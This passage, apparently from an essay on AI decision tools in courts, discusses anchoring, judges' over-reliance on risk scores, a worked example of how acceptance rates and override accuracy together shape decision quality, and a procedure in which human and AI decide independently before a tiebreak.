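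A number can influence judges even if they don't trust its source. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts a study by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals gave sentences closer to a number they had just rolled with two dice. Similarly, reading a language model's recommendation of "36 months" before forming a view may affect a judge who has a low opinion of the model.

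Officials sometimes seem to follow software too readily. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. Some of this agreement may come from cases in which officials would have reached the same view without the tool. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a clearer failure in Turkey, where an enforcement office preferred a model's calculation of rent to undisputed documents.

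### Why a higher acceptance rate can make decisions worse

To improve decisions, judges need to follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. The acceptance rate alone does not show whether they do.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. Judges follow 70% and override 300. To keep things simple, overriding a bad recommendation always produces a good decision, and overriding a good one always produces a bad decision. If p is the share of overrides that fall on bad recommendations, then:

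good decisions = 800 + overrides × p − overrides × (1 − p)

The court then persuades its judges to follow 90% of recommendations, so they override only 100.

| How judges choose what to override | Good decisions at 70% acceptance | Good decisions at 90% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| At random (p = 0.2) | 620 | 740 |
| Fairly well (p = 0.6) | 860 | 820 |
| Fairly well at first, then perfectly (p rises from 0.6 to 1) | 860 | 900 |

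Higher acceptance helps judges who override at random, because most of their overrides replace a good recommendation with a bad decision. It harms judges who are fairly good at spotting errors if they give up good and bad overrides in equal proportion. It helps them if they give up all 120 of their mistaken overrides, even though they must also give up 80 correct ones to reach 90% acceptance. In all three cases the judges finally accept 90% of recommendations, but they make 740, 820 and 900 good decisions respectively.

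With p fixed, more overrides improve decisions only if p is above one half. It has to be higher if judges sometimes replace a bad recommendation with another bad decision. If they correct only half of the bad recommendations they override, p has to be above two-thirds. The judges with a p of 0.6 would then make 770 good decisions at 70% acceptance and 790 at 90%, so they too would do better to override less.

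Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions than they would have by following the score, so they seem to have been closer to the first row. The tenth who did better than the score were closer to the second. A campaign to get judges there to accept the score more often would probably have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges.

Some ways of making a model more acceptable don't raise p. Presenting it as the conventional method may lead people to excuse its errors, and a token human review may satisfy the public without catching errors. Training judges to spot invented citations, as the targeted course in Pakistan did, is more promising because it could raise both acceptance and p.

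Experience alone may not teach judges which recommendations to override, since they seldom discover which of their sentences were right. A court could at least give them practice files containing known legal and factual errors, and tell them afterwards which errors they missed.

### Keeping the two opinions separate

People have a mixed record of telling good advice from bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on topics including medical diagnosis, misinformation and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it correctly disagreed with them, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it wrongly disagreed.

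In about 210 of every 1,000 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong, and in about 130 the reverse was true. At those rates, advice corrected about 71 human errors and introduced about 26 new ones, a net gain of 45 correct answers. Always adopting the AI's answer would have raised the net gain to about 80. Greater acceptance would therefore have helped on average in these tasks, although people who could tell perfectly when the AI was right would have gained 210.

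Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a procedure that does not depend on how well people react to advice. A person and an AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations using the same data, this procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

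Judges and models will rarely choose the same prison sentence, so a court would have to decide how large a gap counts as disagreement. In the earlier example of a model that always recommended 42 months, the judge and the model would differ by more than a year in about 38% of cases. Sending all of those cases to a second judge would be expensive but would do some good, because most of the large gaps come from the first judge's noise, which an independent opinion helps to correct. A second judge would help less with errors that humans and the model share. In the ten datasets, the second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers.
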